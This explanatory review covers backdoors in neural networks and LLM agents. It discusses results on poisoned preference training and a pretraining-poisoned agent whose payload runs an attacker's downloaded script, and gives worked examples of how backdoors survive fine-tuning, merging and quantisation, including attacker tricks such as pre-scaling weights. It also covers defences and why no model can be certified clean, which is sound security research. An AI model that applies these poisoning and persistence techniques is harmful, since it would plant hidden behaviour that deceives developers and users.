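where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. The two-feature model shows how this could happen. If a is the evidence for refusing a harmful request and b is the weight on the trigger, the score for refusing is a without the trigger and a + b with it. If fine-tuning leaves a = 2 and b = −4, the model refuses 88% of the time without the trigger and 12% of the time with it. Suppose preference training then raises a to 6 but leaves b unchanged. The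 score with the trigger becomes +2, so the model refuses 88% of the time even when the trigger is present. An attacker who also poisons the preference data has to lower b from −4 to −8 to restore the old behaviour, whereas in a model without the first backdoor they would have to lower it from 0.

Their results for DPO are consistent with this. In Qwen3-1.7B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of 100%. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone gave 92.8%, and poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone gave 0%. They describe the first two attacks as having the same total budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples may differ.

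In reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model had almost no effect by itself, but in the larger models it preserved an existing backdoor from fine-tuning. Even the combination of poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned comparisons failed on Qwen3-1.7B.

There is less evidence that the backdoor remains after clean training than the word "deactivates" suggests. In the combined attacks, the poisoned preference data came directly after the poisoned fine-tuning, with no clean stage in between. In the one test with a clean stage, the researchers poisoned Llama's fine-tuning data, applied clean DPO, and then used a reward model with 5% poison. The backdoor did not come back. A more direct test would apply clean preference training to a backdoored model and a normal one, then compare how many poisoned examples each needs to learn the backdoor.

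Another result does suggest that part of a backdoor can survive further training. When the fine-tuning data and the DPO data were poisoned with different triggers, the fine-tuning trigger still made Llama's answers slightly more harmful at the end of training. The average score from a clean reward model was 0.44 with that trigger, 1.14 with no trigger, and −5.23 with the DPO trigger.

### An agent poisoned in pretraining

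Hu and colleagues traced the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that were enough to make models produce gibberish. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what this command does at any time by editing the script.

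All the post-training data was clean. The models first learned from about 150,000 examples of command-line work, general instructions and safe answers, then went through DPO on 9,369 pairs about safety. The last stage was GRPO on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check. GRPO is a kind of reinforcement learning that has the model try each task several times and favours the more successful attempts.

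Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's machines.

Their main measure is Pass@32. They give the agent each triggered prompt 32 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count the prompt as a success if the payload appears at least once. This suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one of them to work. It also produces much higher numbers than the usual ASR, for which Pass@1, the share of all attempts that contain the payload, is the closer equivalent. The results after all the post-training, averaged over three runs, were:

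| Model | Company path, Pass@32 | Company path, Pass@1 | Unusual string, Pass@32 | Unusual string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

When prompts contained the company's name, the 4B agent produced the attacker's command in about half of all attempts. The 92.7% figure is the share of these prompts for which it produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

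Comparing the two measures also shows how the payload was distributed over prompts. If every attempt with the unusual string had the same 1.8% chance, independently of the others, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The successes were concentrated in a few prompts. The payload appeared at least once on 10.5% of prompts, and on those it appeared in about 17% of attempts. An attacker who could find out which kinds of prompt work would succeed much more often than the average suggests.

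Clean post-training did not remove either backdoor. In the 4B model, Pass@32 for the company path was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. For the unusual string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Right after pretraining, the two figures were lower, at 30.2% and 0.4%, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format and made the backdoors usable, so testing only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger.

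### Why the two triggers gave such different results

The prompts with the company's path as the trigger asked the agent to set up machines or software, and downloading and running a script is a normal step in that work. The prompts with the unusual string asked for unrelated tasks, such as checking log files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any request to download or install something. For an agent that has learned both the backdoor and its ordinary work, the first kind of prompt gives far more reason to download a script.

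The position of the unusual string seems to have mattered little. It usually appeared inside a pasted message or log. When the researchers put it at a random place in the request instead, Pass@32 was 12.5%, close to the original 10.5%.

Because the trigger and the task changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gap. When the researchers replaced the unusual string with a harmless identifier, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. They describe no such control for the setup requests, so another company's path might also have triggered the payload there. Models trained without poison didn't produce the payload on any prompt.

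The form of the poison also had a large effect. The results in the table come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Hu and colleagues also tried sample conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. For the 4B model, these gave a Pass@32 of only 3.2% with the company path and 0.0% with the unusual string. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a learned pattern of reply but does not correct a false claim about what a situation requires. The sample conversations also used different chat formats from the finished agent's, which may have made the pattern harder to transfer.

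With less poison, the backdoor nearly disappeared. In single runs of the 4B model with the unusual string, Pass@32 was 20.0% at a poison fraction of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% (about 14 of 1,000 prompts) at 0.0005%. The last run contained about 500,000 tokens of poison, slightly more than the 420,000 that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. An amount of poison that reliably plants a simple backdoor in a pretrained model may therefore produce a complicated one that rarely works in the finished agent.

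### Why clean training worked in one study and failed in the other

Sanderson and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same source, a public Anthropic dataset about harmless answers. Training on this data removed nearly all signs of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, but hardly affected one whose payload was a shell command. A likely reason is that the dataset's preferences directly oppose compliance with harmful requests but don't concern shell commands. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their gibberish backdoor survived the same kind of safety training that removed most of the backdoors for harmful requests.

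Sanderson's team also planted the backdoor with around 100 examples during fine-tuning, whereas Hu's team used half a million documents during pretraining. Hu's models went through DPO for only about 220 gradient steps, at a low learning rate. Pass@32 would also reveal a weak backdoor that a single answer to each prompt would usually miss. Nobody has yet planted both payloads in one model at the same stage and put it through the same post-training.

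It is also unclear how model size affects whether backdoors survive. Hu's backdoors became stronger from 0.6B to 4B with the same corpus, and Hubinger's lasted best in the largest models. But individual runs varied widely. For the 1.7B model with the company path, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over three runs. The trend could continue in frontier models, but those also go through far more post-training than 200 command-line tasks.

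### Fine-tuning a model with altered weights

The four-pixel implant shows why clean fine-tuning might not affect a backdoor written into the weights. The implanted unit outputs zero unless all four pixels are lit. Gradient descent changes the unit's output weight in proportion to that output, and changes its input weights only when the ReLU is active. All six gradients are therefore zero on a clean image.

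Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps multiply each of the six numbers by about 0.905. The unit's output and its output weight both shrink by that factor, so the implant adds 8.2 to the target class instead of 10, which is still enough to work.

Real implants are less isolated. The activations of the neurons in Lazarus are never exactly zero, so these neurons receive a small gradient even on ordinary text. They also depend on the outputs of earlier layers, and fine-tuning can change those outputs until the trigger no longer produces the activations the attacker expected.

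The measured results come from older models. The road-sign backdoor in *BadNets* still had some effect after retraining on Swedish signs. The backdoors in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* also survived the victim's fine-tuning, but the attackers had designed them to do so.

An attacker can even make customising the model one of the conditions for activating a backdoor. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, BadBone (2026) hides a backdoor in a general image model that works only after the victim has customised the model with a lightweight method called prompt learning.

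### Merging and quantisation

People often merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose someone averages the network with the four-pixel implant and its clean original, in which the spare unit had only zeros. The input weights become 0.5, the bias −1.75 and the output weight 10. With all four pixels lit, the unit now adds

10 × (4 × 0.5 − 1.75) = 2.5

to the target class instead of 10. A class with a probability of 0.1% rises to only 1.2%, so the backdoor hardly ever succeeds. But an attacker who expects this can set the output weight to 80 at the start. The merged unit then adds 10 as intended, and the extra strength doesn't affect clean images, because the unit is silent on them.

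Merging weakens a rank-one edit less. The edit changes one weight matrix, so averaging the edited model with the original halves the change, and the layer's output for the trigger moves halfway to the attacker's value. Merging doesn't dilute the backdoor if both models inherited it from the same base. This is more likely with poisoned pretraining data, since every version of the base model may have the backdoor.

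Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a few allowed values. It can push a backdoor in either direction. If the allowed values are 0.3 apart, the implant's input weights of 1 become 0.9. The four pixels then add up to 3.6, just over the threshold of 3.5, and the unit adds 2. If the values are 0.35 apart, the weights become 1.05 and the unit adds 14. (Both cases leave the bias and the output weight as they were.)

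A backdoor from fine-tuning may well keep most of its strength after quantisation, because its small changes are spread over many weights and the effects of rounding tend to cancel out. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, for example, rounding erases a change from 0.51 to 0.54, because both become 0.5, but enlarges a change from 0.54 to 0.56 fivefold, because those become 0.5 and 0.6. An attacker can also test a quantised copy before publishing the model, or exploit the rounding. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* describes backdoors that become active only when a user compresses the model.

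These calculations show what can happen to a simple implant, but they cannot replace measurements on large language models. The experiments on clean training do not show whether backdoors written into the weights last longer than poisoned ones, because Souly's, Sanderson's and Hu's teams all used poisoned data. A fair test would use both methods to put the same trigger and payload into copies of one model, with the same initial ASR, and then fine-tune, merge and quantise the copies in the same way.

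### Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning

If a defender knows the trigger, removing the backdoor by fine-tuning is simple in principle. In the two-feature model, the backdoored network confidently classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, with a score of −2. The defender labels this example "stop" and trains on it. The gradient on the trigger weight has the same size as during the attack but the opposite sign, so after training on this example six times, the model gives the right answer again.

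Before training a model to ignore a backdoor trigger, the defender usually has to reconstruct that trigger. The reconstruction may be incomplete or may exploit a different weakness in the model, so training on it can leave the real trigger working.

Some methods try to make the network forget the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe Selective Amnesia, or SEAM, which first trains the network on clean images with random labels until it has lost both its normal skill and the backdoor. It then restores the normal skill by training on a small set of correctly labelled images. These images don't contain the trigger, so they don't retrain the payload. A second method, ETF-FT, replaces the network's last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes everything else on clean data. Reese and colleagues call both methods promising, but both need suitable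 clean data, which can be expensive in fields such as medical imaging.

### Pruning

Pruning removes neurons or weights by setting them to zero. A common version targets neurons that barely activate on clean inputs, because a backdoor may be using them. It would remove the four-pixel implant completely without harming the network's normal performance. The dormant neurons in Lazarus would also be likely targets.

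Amgain and colleagues found that data poisoning often spreads the response to a trigger over many neurons. Many of those neurons also help process clean inputs, so removing them lowers clean accuracy. An attacker who writes the weights can put the backdoor in neurons that the network needs for clean inputs. Fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning on clean data to try to recover the lost accuracy.

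The TrojAI programme measured both sides of this trade-off with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A perfect method scores 1. If a method cuts the ASR from 100% to 24% but cuts accuracy from 100% to 71%, it scores 0.76 × 0.71 ≈ 0.54. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the score.

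The programme compared simple weight pruning with two methods that use an additional network. This network reads the activations inside a suspect image classifier and either rejects a suspicious input or corrects the activations:

| Method | ASR afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, models without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
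| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Pruning scored only 0.52 on fidelity. It left about a quarter of the attacks working and did the most damage to clean models. Pruning every downloaded model as a precaution would ruin many clean ones.

The other two methods gave better results, but with conditions. The additional network was trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored with patches, and needed 300 reference images. It also has to run alongside the model, whose weights still contain the backdoor, so anyone who copies only those weights gets a backdoored model.

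### Distillation

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher. A defender could use the backdoored model as the teacher and train a new student on its answers to clean inputs. These inputs don't contain the trigger, so the student sees no direct examples of the payload. However, the student needs enough data to learn the whole task again, and Draganov and colleagues' results suggest that a language model's ordinary answers can pass on more than is visible in them.

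Another version uses the backdoored model as the student, which adjusts its weights to attend to the same parts of an image as the teacher. Reese and colleagues cite work that neutralised backdoors this way with 5% of the clean training data, but they don't say how much accuracy the student lost.

For language models, Tele-LoRA uses a model's activations on harmless sentences to predict a LoRA adapter that should suppress the backdoor. A user can merge the adapter into the weights, so it doesn't slow the model down. The predictor first has to learn from models with known backdoors, and it may not work against kinds of attack that those models didn't include.

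### Why nobody can certify that a model is clean

Reese and colleagues say that, after several years of competition between research teams, completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the backdoor is completely gone.

Removing a backdoor is difficult partly because it is hard to measure whether the removal worked. If a defender knows the trigger, tries it on 300 prompts and never sees the payload, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the trigger's success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an agent that encountered the trigger 32 times would still have a 28% chance of producing the payload at least once, if the attempts were independent. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the rate. Adding noise to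 the inputs may stop some triggers without anyone finding them, but it doesn't change the weights.

A developer can undo a weight edit by restoring a trusted copy of the model saved before the edit. Undoing data poisoning in the same way means returning to a checkpoint from before the poisoning, removing the poison from the data and training again. This takes little compute if the poison entered during a short fine-tuning run. If the poison was scattered through a pretraining corpus, the developer has to repeat pretraining, the stage that uses the most compute, and the model will train again on any poisoned documents that the search missed.
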